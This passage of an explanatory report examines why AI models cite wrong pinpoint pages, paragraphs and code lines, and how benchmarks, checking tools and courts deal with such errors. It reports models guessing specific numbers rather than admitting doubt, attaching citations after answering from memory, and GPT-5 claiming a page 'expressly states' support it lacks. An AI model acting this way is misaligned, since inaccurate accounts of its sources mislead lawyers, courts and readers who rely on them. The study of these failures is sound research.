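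Invented numbers can show how the formula applies to pinpoints. Suppose ten million training examples each link a point of law to a paragraph, 40% of them appear once, and every judgment has at least 100 wrong paragraphs to choose from. The bound is then 0.40 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.34, minus δ. A well-calibrated model would give the wrong paragraph at least a third of the time.

Kalai and Vempala point out that authors, universities and indexes all list publications, so most titles appear many times and there is no statistical need for a model to invent them. But a citation to the paragraph that supports a particular point may appear in only one later judgment, or in none. The argument about birthdays plausibly extends to paragraph numbers, though this is a conjecture.

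The explanation that locators recur less often than titles fits some locators better than others. A full reference to an article gives its page range along with its title, so the two can recur about equally often. The section numbers of a major statute also recur, which may help explain why the best models almost never invent a section of Thai law.

Tests with references partly support the idea that repetition matters. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references to computer science papers almost word for word if they had more than about 1,000 citations. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model began to shift from inventing plausible records to recalling real ones at about 90 citations, and reproduced most records nearly exactly at about 1,200. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, since volume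 and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. One possible reason is that many reference lists omit the pages or cite another version of the paper.

The mathematical bound also applies only to base models, which have had just the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues note that a system that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" when it found none would never hallucinate.

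### Rewards and formats that favour a guess

Later training could teach models to leave out numbers they are unsure of, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero. A page number with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than leaving the number out.

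"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60% sure of a page number would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing, so it should leave the number out.

Guesses also tend to be specific. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who write "September 30" in an exam when they only know that something happened in autumn. The equivalent in a legal citation is writing "at 767" for a passage known only to be near the end of the opinion. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

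The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but its effect on locators is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have trained models under both scoring rules and then counted the wrong page numbers in their citations.

The required format may have a similar effect. A legal citation has a set place for the pinpoint page and looks unfinished without one. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* told GPT-4.1 to return structured data without explanations, which left no room for "I don't know". The paper cites earlier research for the view that such limits encourage plausible inventions, but does not measure the effect itself. A format does not always make a model supply a number. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, the models left out 24.9% of issue numbers and 16.0% of DOIs.

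Models could still warn the reader in the surrounding text, but they rarely do. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no expression of doubt in 75.3% of models' wrong answers, compared with 88.9% of their right ones. These were general questions, not citations, but the small difference suggests that a missing warning is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### Parallel editions and missing page marks

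One passage can have several correct page numbers. US Supreme Court opinions, for example, appear in more than one series of reports. A model trained on text that cites different series may combine the volume number from one with the page number from another.

This is plausible, but the evidence from science is mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch found both a preprint and a published version for 44.8% of the quantum computing papers they first sampled, but for only 0.4% of the medical ones. If parallel versions were a major cause of error, quantum computing should have had the worst results. But the models got 86.8% of the bibliographic fields right in quantum computing, compared with 77.7% in medicine. The scoring accepted details from any version, which may have hidden some confusion. When a person rechecked 76 doubtful DOIs, 29 belonged to another version of the right paper.

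Retrieval can also remove the numbers before the model sees the text. Search systems usually split documents into short chunks, and the page number or section heading often ends up in another chunk or disappears. If a printed page holds about 600 tokens (the word pieces that models process) and each chunk holds 100, only one chunk in six contains the page number, and a model that receives one of the other five has no number to copy.

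In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) used chunks of this kind, dividing Wikipedia into 100-token passages and adding only the article's title to each. A model can cite the right article from such a passage but may be unable to name the section. They were studying something else and didn't need section names, so their work illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The number of wrong locators that arise this way is unknown.

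### Citations added after the claim

A model can answer from memory and look for a matching source afterwards, though people tend to assume that it reads a passage first and bases its claim on it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced it.

In their example, a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If it then cites a document that says so, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the document only praises Berlin's nightlife, the citation is also incorrect.

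They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere designed to answer from retrieved documents. Cohere's standard prompt has the model choose the documents to cite, write an answer without citations and then write it again with them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The results cover the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer:

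| Document with the added phrase | Model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| Document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 12% is the clearest evidence, because an isolated phrase in a random document supports nothing. In a relevant document, the added words may make sense next to the existing text, so some of those citations could be reasonable. The test covered only one model, which is now old. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test and adds a control.

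*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test that replaces a fact throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asks the model to answer again. If the answer still gives the original fact, that fact came from the model's memory. An ordinary support check cannot detect this, because the original passage does support the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies components inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that influence whether it adds a citation. Changing them can make the model supply missing citations.

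An unfaithful pinpoint can still be right. The conjecture is that looking for support after writing a claim makes misplaced pinpoints more likely, because a search for matching words finds passages that mention the subject even if they don't support the claim. In a judgment, that could be the paragraph that summarises a party's argument instead of the one in which the court accepts or rejects it.

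Rao and Callison-Burch often saw a model find the right paper but give details that did not match it. This suggests that the model wrote the details from memory, but they could not confirm this because the search tools do not show which details a model copied. More searching did not guarantee better results. Gemini 3 Flash got more fields right than GPT-5 (88.9% against 81.4%), although it consulted a median of eight sources per reference and GPT-5 consulted 50.

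### Software that attaches the locator

Most of these causes matter only if the model has to write the number itself. A developer can avoid that in four steps:

1. Software divides the source into passages and stores the title, edition and locator of each.
2. It gives the model the relevant passages with simple labels, such as P7.
3. The model puts a label after each claim.
4. Software replaces the label with the stored locator.

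Szeider built a system of this kind for whole references. It connects a chatbot to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. When the model finds a paper, it passes the paper's database key to the software. The software fetches the record and later writes it to a file, so the model never handles the authors, pages or DOI.

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 papers from vague descriptions such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Szeider compared three methods and ran each of them three times:

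| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, software copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Missing authors | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The false details included invented page numbers and altered names, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for "Ma'mon Abu Hammad". These errors disappeared once the model had the database, even when it still wrote the reference itself. Using software to copy the details fixed a different problem, which was missing DOIs, volumes and page numbers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving models reliable records, but it does not show that a model often mistypes numbers when it has the right record.

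The correct answers also came from DBLP, so once the model chose the right paper, a copied record was certain to match them exactly. The page numbers were page ranges, not pinpoints.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested a less strict version. After the model wrote a reference, their software looked up the official record, and the model used it to correct the reference. The share of completely correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and accuracy for pages rose by 13 percentage points. The model introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when it had to search, look up the record and write the reference in one process. When the model had mixed in details from a different paper, only 14.3% of the references became fully correct.

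### File and line citations in code

Programmers also use pinpoints, such as "routing/map.py:498-512" for lines 498 to 512 of a file. Arafat (2025) studied these references with 180 questions about 30 software projects written in Python.

Without access to the code, ChatGPT cited a file, auth/validator.py, that did not exist, and Code Llama, an older model from Meta, cited lines 800 to 850 of a file that ends at line 664. Line numbers also change when someone adds or removes lines above them. Some references were 10 to 50 lines off. Arafat attributes these to outdated training data, which would make them version errors.

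Arafat's system stores the file name and line numbers with each piece of code it retrieves. Six small open models had to answer questions and cite files and lines in a fixed format. The system accepted a citation if its lines overlapped with the retrieved code. If a model gave no usable citation, the system added the location of the highest-ranked piece.

According to Arafat, 92% of the answers ended up with a valid citation. The software supplied about a third of these citations because the models often ignored the required format. DeepSeek-Coder cited correctly on its own in 88% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 62%.

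"Valid" is a weak standard here. If the retrieved code covers lines 492 to 664, a citation to lines 660 to 700 passes, although 36 of its 41 lines are outside that range. Arafat's claim of "zero hallucinations" means only that every accepted citation overlapped with code the model had received. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often the check rejected good citations, with none in one place and one in 32 in another. It shows the method is workable, but its exact figures are less reliable.

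### Real passages that do not support the claim

Software can guarantee that the source exists, that its name and number match, and that it contains the cited location. If the stored record includes the edition, software can also check that the edition is the applicable one. It cannot guarantee that the passage supports the claim, because the model still chooses the passage.

If a model cites the fictional Harbour Lighting Act's provision on lamp height to support a claim about fines, the software will print "section 14(2)(b)" correctly, but the citation will still be wrong.

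References attached by software can have real locators that point to the wrong material. In Szeider's test, the model chose the wrong paper in 15% to 19% of cases with all three methods, partly because the descriptions were vague. Copying the record then gave those wrong papers correct page numbers. In Arafat's test, the highest-ranked piece of code was relevant 87% of the time, so roughly one in eight of the locations the software added may have been real but useless.

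When software copies locators from the source, the remaining errors can also be harder to notice. If the model chooses the wrong passage, the citation still points to a real paragraph, unlike Deloitte's citation of the nonexistent paragraphs 47 to 50 of the *Amato* orders.

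## Whether a wrong pinpoint can be caught

A misplaced pinpoint fails only the last of the five checks, the support check. To catch the error, a checker needs the text of the opinion with its page numbers and must judge whether the cited page supports the claim. Two studies from 2026 tested AI models on this task with US case law. The models had to find the opinions themselves in one study and received the text of the cited page in the other. Together the studies help show how often models fail because they lack the text and how often because they misjudge it.

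### The LePhantomCite benchmark

The Princeton dataset LePhantomCite, by Liu and colleagues, contains 1,300 short texts. One thousand are excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are older models' statements of what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw, a subscription database, and found only 42 correct. In total, the dataset has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

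Some errors are harder to catch than others partly because of how the researchers made them. The non-existent cases are cited to series of law reports that do not exist, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", so a model that can recognize the real series can spot the error without looking anything up. The wrong pincites point to an earlier page of the same opinion, so a model has to open the opinion to find the error. Chatbots often invent cases in real series, so the benchmark probably makes invented cases look easier to catch than they are.

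The test used 390 of the texts. Five models worked as agents, with up to 30 steps per text. In each step an agent could search the web, read part of an opinion or search CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The agent kept a written list of what it had confirmed and what was still open. The test also included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running Opus 4.8. It had similar search tools but its own way of working.

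The table gives the percentage of errors that three of the systems found, with the published margins of error. The last row gives their precision, the share of their warnings that were right.

| Error | Number in dataset | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.5 ± 8.6 |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.5 ± 4.7 | 83.8 ± 9.9 |
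| **Incorrect pincite** | **177** | **52.8 ± 16.1** | **50.9 ± 13.7** | **3.6 ± 14.0** |
| Verbatim misquote | 167 | 95.2 ± 6.1 | 64.3 ± 14.8 | 71.7 ± 7.9 |
| Content misrepresentation | 416 | 83.2 ± 6.4 | 48.9 ± 8.7 | 66.4 ± 4.5 |
| All errors | 1,107 | 84.4 ± 4.2 | 65.0 ± 5.1 | 62.8 ± 5.6 |
| Precision | – | 40.8 ± 4.3 | 28.9 ± 4.1 | 76.1 ± 5.6 |

The other three models found 18.9% to 26.4% of the wrong pages. Every system except the smallest, Qwen3-8B, found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names.

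The figures for wrong pages rest on few examples. The five agents' percentages are consistent with a test set of 53 wrong pages, of which GPT-5 found 28 and Qwen3.6-27B found 27. GPT-5's margin of error is 16 points, so its true recall could be anywhere from 37% to 69%. Claude Code's 3.6% corresponds to finding about two wrong pages. Its published margin is larger than 3.6 points, which would allow an impossible recall below zero. A standard calculation for two finds in about 55 gives a range of roughly 1% to 12%, still far below GPT-5's.

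Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, can be calculated only for all types of error together, because the systems did not have to say which type they had found. About six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms, compared with one in four of Claude Code's. The researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the citations, far more than a careful lawyer's brief would contain. In such a brief, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

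The missing labels also affect recall. The scoring program counted an error as found if the text the model flagged overlapped with the faulty citation. A model that flagged a real case as nonexistent would therefore get credit for catching the wrong page number in the citation.

Claude Code's low score may partly reflect its instructions. The agents' full prompt includes instructions for reading page marks and for counting a wrong page as an error even if the quotation is right. Claude Code's shorter prompt omitted the section on choosing actions, which contains much of this guidance. Claude Code may have detected some wrong pages but left them out as too minor to report, so its 3.6% score is weak evidence of what Opus 4.8 can detect.

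### Missing page numbers

Liu and colleagues blame the low scores mainly on missing data. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the official page numbers come from commercial publishers. For many cases, only Westlaw and LexisNexis provide them. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Vaquill AI's *Is CourtListener Reliable?* quotes the database's documentation, which states that opinions collected from court websites "do not have every page number and every citation".

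The agents were prompted not to report a wrong page if the opinion had no page marks. This is sensible because a missing number proves nothing about the citation, but an agent that follows the rule will miss every wrong page cited from such an opinion.

Missing page numbers can explain only part of the result. If a fifth of the 53 relevant opinions lacked them, that would account for 10 or 11 of the 25 wrong pages that GPT-5 missed. This estimate is rough because the share may have been different for these 53 opinions. Some opinions may also have had page numbers from a different series than the one the brief cited.

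The researchers' analysis of GPT-5's misses supports the same conclusion. Their percentages fit a total of 49 missed errors, of which 25 were wrong pages and 24 were other errors. The agent ran out of steps in 18 of the 49 cases, and in 15 it failed in some other way, such as stopping early or giving its answer in the wrong format. Unless these two groups overlap, they account for 33 misses, so at least nine of those must be wrong pages. Missing data may still have caused some of these, because an agent can use up its steps looking for a page number.

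The step limit would matter even more for whole briefs. The median text in the dataset has two citations, and GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per text. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

Gaps in the free data also cause false alarms. About a tenth of the citations in the original briefs are not in CourtListener, often because they use a Westlaw or Lexis number. The test set included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as faulty, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of them in other ways, for instance by finding a later opinion that cited the same case.

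Courts that number their paragraphs avoid much of this problem, because the numbers are part of the text the court publishes. *LegalPincite*, a dataset built from judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, links individual paragraphs to the exact paragraphs they cite. Canadian courts also number their paragraphs, and CanLII, a free database, has nearly all judgments since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected people to check AI citations with "a simple search on CanLII". Americans without a subscription often cannot check citations this way.

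### The *Mohawk* example

Liu and colleagues print part of GPT-5's log for one excerpt from a brief. The brief cites "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09" for two quotations, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs". *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* is a 2009 Supreme Court decision about when a party can appeal before a case has ended. It starts on page 599 of volume 130 of the *Supreme Court Reporter*. The brief has already given the full citation, so it uses a short form that includes the pinpoint pages but omits the starting page.

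1. In step 2, GPT-5 looked up the short form on CourtListener. The database searched for a case starting on page 608 and returned "not found". GPT-5 noted that this cast some doubt on the page.
2. In step 3, it looked up page 599 instead and found the case.
3. In step 4, it downloaded the opinion. The copy was the slip opinion, the version that the Court issues on the day of the decision, which does not have the *Reporter*'s page numbers.
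4. By step 28, it had found both quotations in the opinion but still had no page for either. It searched the web and found two other documents that quote the same phrases. One refers to pages 5 and 11 of the slip opinion. The other, from a committee on court rules, gives page 605 for "swallow" and page 608 for "institutional costs".

GPT-5 confirmed the case and the quotations but left the page as "pending". Liu and colleagues present this as a success because the agent did not treat missing page numbers as a wrong citation.

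The last search turned up a discrepancy that GPT-5 did not record in its notes. The brief gives pages 608–09 for both phrases, while the committee's document places the first on page 605. The opinion may use similar words twice, or the brief may give the wrong pages for one of the phrases. A lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could settle this by checking those pages.

The simple lookup in the first step correctly answered the query with "not found", but a program that treats that answer as proof that the case was invented would reject a valid citation to a well-known decision.

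### Results when models receive the cited page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, supplied the cited text, so models did not have to find it. Each model received a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or pages, or the whole opinion if the citation had no pinpoint. The model had to answer whether the citation supported the claim and give a reason.

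The citations came from two existing collections, one of court opinions and one of briefs. Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, used only citations to cases that directly support a legal rule, and introduced errors that were increasingly hard to catch. The easiest errors gave an unrelated case. Harder ones, used only for the court opinions, gave a different case cited nearby. The hardest gave the right case but the wrong page.

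The study tested 13 models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases but did much worse on wrong pages, as the table shows for five of them. A false alarm here is a correct citation that the model rejected.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, opinions | False alarms, opinions | Wrong pages caught, briefs | False alarms, briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
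| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but only because it rejected citations so readily, including more than a third of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least likely to reject a citation and missed the most errors. Similarly, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised few false alarms in the Princeton test and found few wrong pages.

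Suppose an opinion has 100 pinpoint citations and five of them are wrong. At the rates for GPT-5.4 with reasoning, the model would catch three of the five and also flag 12 of the 95 correct ones. A person would have to look up 15 pages to find three errors, and two errors would remain. That is less work than checking all 100 pages, but if every page matters, a person still has to check them all.

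The results for briefs are less certain than for opinions because only 145 of the case citations from briefs had a pinpoint, compared with 1,074 from opinions. Verma suggests that briefs make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but did not test this.

Some of the altered pages may also support the claim by chance. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the intended labels. Their labels matched the intended ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A few of the models' "misses" may therefore have been correct, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a miss rate of 40% or more.

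### Invented support

Verma also read the reasons GPT-5 gave for accepting wrong pages. In about two-thirds of these cases, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that supports the claim, although the page contains no such text.

One of these citations was to a 1993 decision on investors' claims against a Donald Trump casino. The paragraph quoted a rule from page 364 that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and quoted a sentence about context that is not on page 371.

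Many of the test paragraphs quote the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 accepted an altered page number for one of these paragraphs, the quotation was missing from that page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have exposed the error. In the other 8%, the quotation appeared on the page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of them.

One possible reason for the invented support is that the model draws on what it learned about the case in training and attributes it to the page it was given. When GPT-5 was given page 2355 of *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, a leading decision on age discrimination, it quoted the rule that age must be the "but-for" cause of an employer's decision. The case does establish that rule, but on page 2352.

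In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported, contradicted or did not address a claim. One claim was that an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of an accident that injured someone. The decision identified the traffic law only by its number, but most of the models marked the claim as supported, presumably because they had learned in training what that law covers.

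Verma then tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to check that quoted words appear on the page, to distinguish a page that supports the claim from one that only shares its topic, and not to say that a page "expressly states" something unless it does. The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. All the models caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught 73.2% of wrong pages, up from 59.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 13.1% to 19.5%.

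Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general, not better at telling right pages from wrong ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false-alarm rate on court opinions tripled to 36.4%. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because the share of wrong pages it caught in briefs rose from 54.0% to 77.3%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%. Part of Opus's problem was therefore that it had been applying too lenient a standard, which better instructions made stricter.

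### Lack of access and poor judgement

Models miss wrong pinpoints both because they don't have the right page and because they overlook errors when they do. GPT-5 took part in both studies, and on briefs it caught 52.8% of wrong pages when it had to find the opinions and 77.0% when it received the page. The studies also used different citations, prompts and ways of altering pages, so access may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that giving a model the right page helps considerably, and that GPT-5 would still miss about a quarter of the errors in briefs and a larger share in court opinions.

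Models may judge poorly because a wrong page rarely contradicts the claim. It usually discusses something else, so the model has to notice that support is missing. Demir and Canbaz found this harder for models than noticing a contradiction. Across the seven models, 15.4% of the claims that a decision did not address were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that it contradicted.

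With the whole opinion available, though, the best model in that study, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the 3,396 claims correctly. The researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to build the dataset, which may have helped it, but two other models reached 94% or 95%. The study shows that models can often identify whether a case supports a claim, but it didn't test whether they can do the same for a cited page, because none of the claims had a page number.

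These results suggest that a checker could ask the model to find the supporting passage anywhere in the opinion, then use software to compare that passage's page with the cited one, instead of asking the model whether page 371 supports the claim. For a direct quotation, the software could do both steps by searching the text. Verma also proposes separating the search for the passage from the judgement about it. The Princeton agents had a search function that reported the page of each match if the opinion had page marks, but nobody seems to have tested the method by itself on wrong pinpoints. The method would need an exception for opinions that make the same point twice.

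Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026. The newest models in them are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and there seems to be no published test of later models on wrong pages. Newer models may well do better. In the VeriCite test of scientific citations, GPT-6.1 Sol and others were good at noticing when a passage did not support a claim. But progress in Verma's test was uneven. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

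### Wrong pages in real documents

Both studies measure how well models find planted errors, not how often a chatbot cites a wrong page. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts to eight models that had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for court documents like those in which judges had found invented cases. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

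About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Part of the increase may be because newer models cite less famous decisions than GPT-3.5 did.

These rates include only citations to cases that do not exist and citations whose case name does not match the volume and page. One false citation in the experiment was "*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53". The researchers counted it as false because the volume and page belong to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum*. If the name had been right, the citation would have passed, whatever was on pages 352 and 353. More than nine in ten of GPT-5.1's citations passed this check, but the researchers did not report how many of those had wrong pincites.

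People also cite wrong pages, but how often they do so is unknown too. While reviewing GPT-5's apparent false alarms, Liu and colleagues found 17 small errors in the original briefs, including two wrong page citations. One brief cited page 67 instead of page 68 of a Supreme Court decision, and another cited pages 815–16 of a case instead of page 809. The researchers were reviewing warnings about invented cases, mismatched names and misquotations, not warnings about pages, so they may have missed other wrong pages. If a model correctly flagged an error that was already in a brief, the scoring would have counted it as a false alarm, so GPT-5's real precision is probably somewhat higher than 40.8%.

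### What checking tools cover

Commercial and free tools now check the citations in a document automatically, but most of them do not compare the claim with the cited page. As Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes, a database lookup is enough only for invented cases and mismatched names. In terms of the five checks, the main tools do the following:

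- CourtListener's lookup performs the existence check. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, it searches about 18 million citations by volume, reporter and page, and returns the matching decision. The user or another program can then compare the names, which completes the match check. The documentation describes no check of pinpoints, later history or support.
- GhostCite, a free tool that uses CourtListener's data, performs the existence check and part of the match check. Rule26 AI's *GhostCite* says it also flags quotations that do not appear in the cited opinion. That covers part of the support check, but a real quotation with the wrong page would pass.
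- Counsel Stack has a longer list of errors, including wrong names, courts and years, invented quotations and holdings stretched too far. It also performs the location check, with a warning for a pinpoint outside the opinion's page range.
- KeyCite on Westlaw and Shepard's on Lexis are citators, services that show how later decisions have treated a case. They perform the version check for case law and, because an invented case has no entry, the existence check.
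- PelAIkan is the work of Damien Charlotin, who also maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes it as an automated reference checker that also detects hallucinations, but does not list its checks.

The page-range warning would flag a citation to page 900 of an opinion that ends on page 780, but it would miss every wrong page in the Princeton test, because all of them lie within the right opinion.

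Citators usually work at the level of the whole case, so a warning may concern a part of the opinion that the writer did not rely on. Filevine, a legal software company, released its own citator in 2026. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite with Its Own AI Case Law* (2026) reports the company's claim that other tools "apply treatment signals to entire opinions", while its own works on a passage that the user selects. This makes the check for later treatment more precise, but it does not check the pinpoint, because the user has already chosen the passage.

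Westlaw and Lexis are best placed to check whether a cited page is correct, since they have both the opinions and the official page numbers. Both sell tools that examine the citations and quotations in an uploaded brief. There seems to be no independent test of how many wrong page numbers those tools catch.

Many of the checkers also ignore statutes. CourtListener's lookup skips statutes, law journals, and the short forms "id." and "supra", which refer back to an earlier citation. These short forms often carry a pinpoint, as in the brief that cited "Id. at 815-16" instead of page 809. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) notes that LawDroid's tool and a similar one from Descrybe check only case citations. A brief that cites the wrong subsection of the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act would therefore pass without a warning.

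The location check is easier for statutes than for cases because it needs only a list of valid sections, as in the Thai study. But both main studies in this field left statutes out, so nobody knows whether models are better at spotting a wrong subsection than a wrong page.

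## What courts do about wrong references

Judges and opposing lawyers find some of the wrong references that software misses. The lawyer who signed the brief may then face a sanction, such as a fine, an order to pay the other side's legal fees or a suspension. Courts have sanctioned many lawyers for invented cases and quotations, but there seems to be no reported sanction for a wrong page number alone.

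### The database of hallucination cases

The main public record is Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It covers decisions where a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, and a few where AI use was only alleged. The database had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

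Not every entry in the database records a sanction. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 2,184 cases listed in October. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. An amount of money was listed in 158, with a median of $3,000, but these amounts include both fines and legal fees.

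The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models. Later additions may reduce the decline. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the fourth quarter had only 117 cases by then, so at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier periods. Fewer cases could also mean that the remaining errors are harder to notice. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees only the cases in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

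The database records the kind of error in each case. The table counts these categories in the 50 most recent decisions from an older copy of Charlotin's list. The decisions date from 9 to 23 January 2026, and each can fall into several categories.

| Category | Check that fails | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | Existence | 47 |
| Misrepresented | Support | 17 |
| False quotes | Support | 10 |
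| Outdated advice | Version | 2 |

None of the 50 has a category for a wrong pinpoint. A decision about one would probably appear under "misrepresented", together with decisions about cited cases that don't support the claim anywhere. The legal database Lexis is introducing labels that explain what is wrong with a hallucinated citation, but it also has no label for wrong pinpoints. According to UNC Law Library, the labels cover invented citations, invented names attached to real citations, invented quotations and invented holdings. The number of court decisions about wrong pinpoints is therefore unknown.

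### Penalties for invented cases

In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion, as Charlotin records.

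Judge Castel attached one of the invented opinions to the ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis loaded the invented opinion's text into their databases, with links to the other invented cases it cited, but removed it within a few days.

Some later penalties are much heavier. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal judge in Oregon imposed about $110,000 in fines and legal fees on two lawyers. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes the judge calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The number of false citations was only part of the reason. According to Vaquill, the lawyers had deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a coverup.

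Other courts have used penalties that affect the case itself. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case and barred two of them from the district's courts for two years, the law firm Steptoe reports. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition whose supporting documents cited nonexistent cases and contained invented quotations. The order was one of the court's first two about false AI-generated material, according to the State of Oregon. A dismissal hurts the people who brought the case, even if a lawyer made the error.

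### Real cases with invented quotations

Courts can sanction lawyers even when the cases they cite are real. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a defamation case in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the defendant's lawyer, Tyrone Blackburn, cited real decisions and often gave exact pages, but the quotations were false. He attributed two quotations to page 430 of *Franklin Prescriptions v. New York Times*, and the judge listed both as fabricated.

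Judge Stickman noticed the problem while reviewing the briefs, which also contained invented quotations from the judge's own earlier opinion in the same case. The other side had found errors too. Blackburn's reply accused them of misquoting cases, but contained more quotations that were partly invented. The judge struck both of Blackburn's briefs and refused to consider their arguments. Blackburn later had to pay more than $76,000 towards the other side's legal fees, according to ChurchLeaders' *TD Jakes Defamation Lawsuit Update*.

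Judge Stickman criticised the invented quotations and the misuse of the cases, but did not treat the page numbers as a separate fault. There was little reason to, because an invented quotation has no correct page number.

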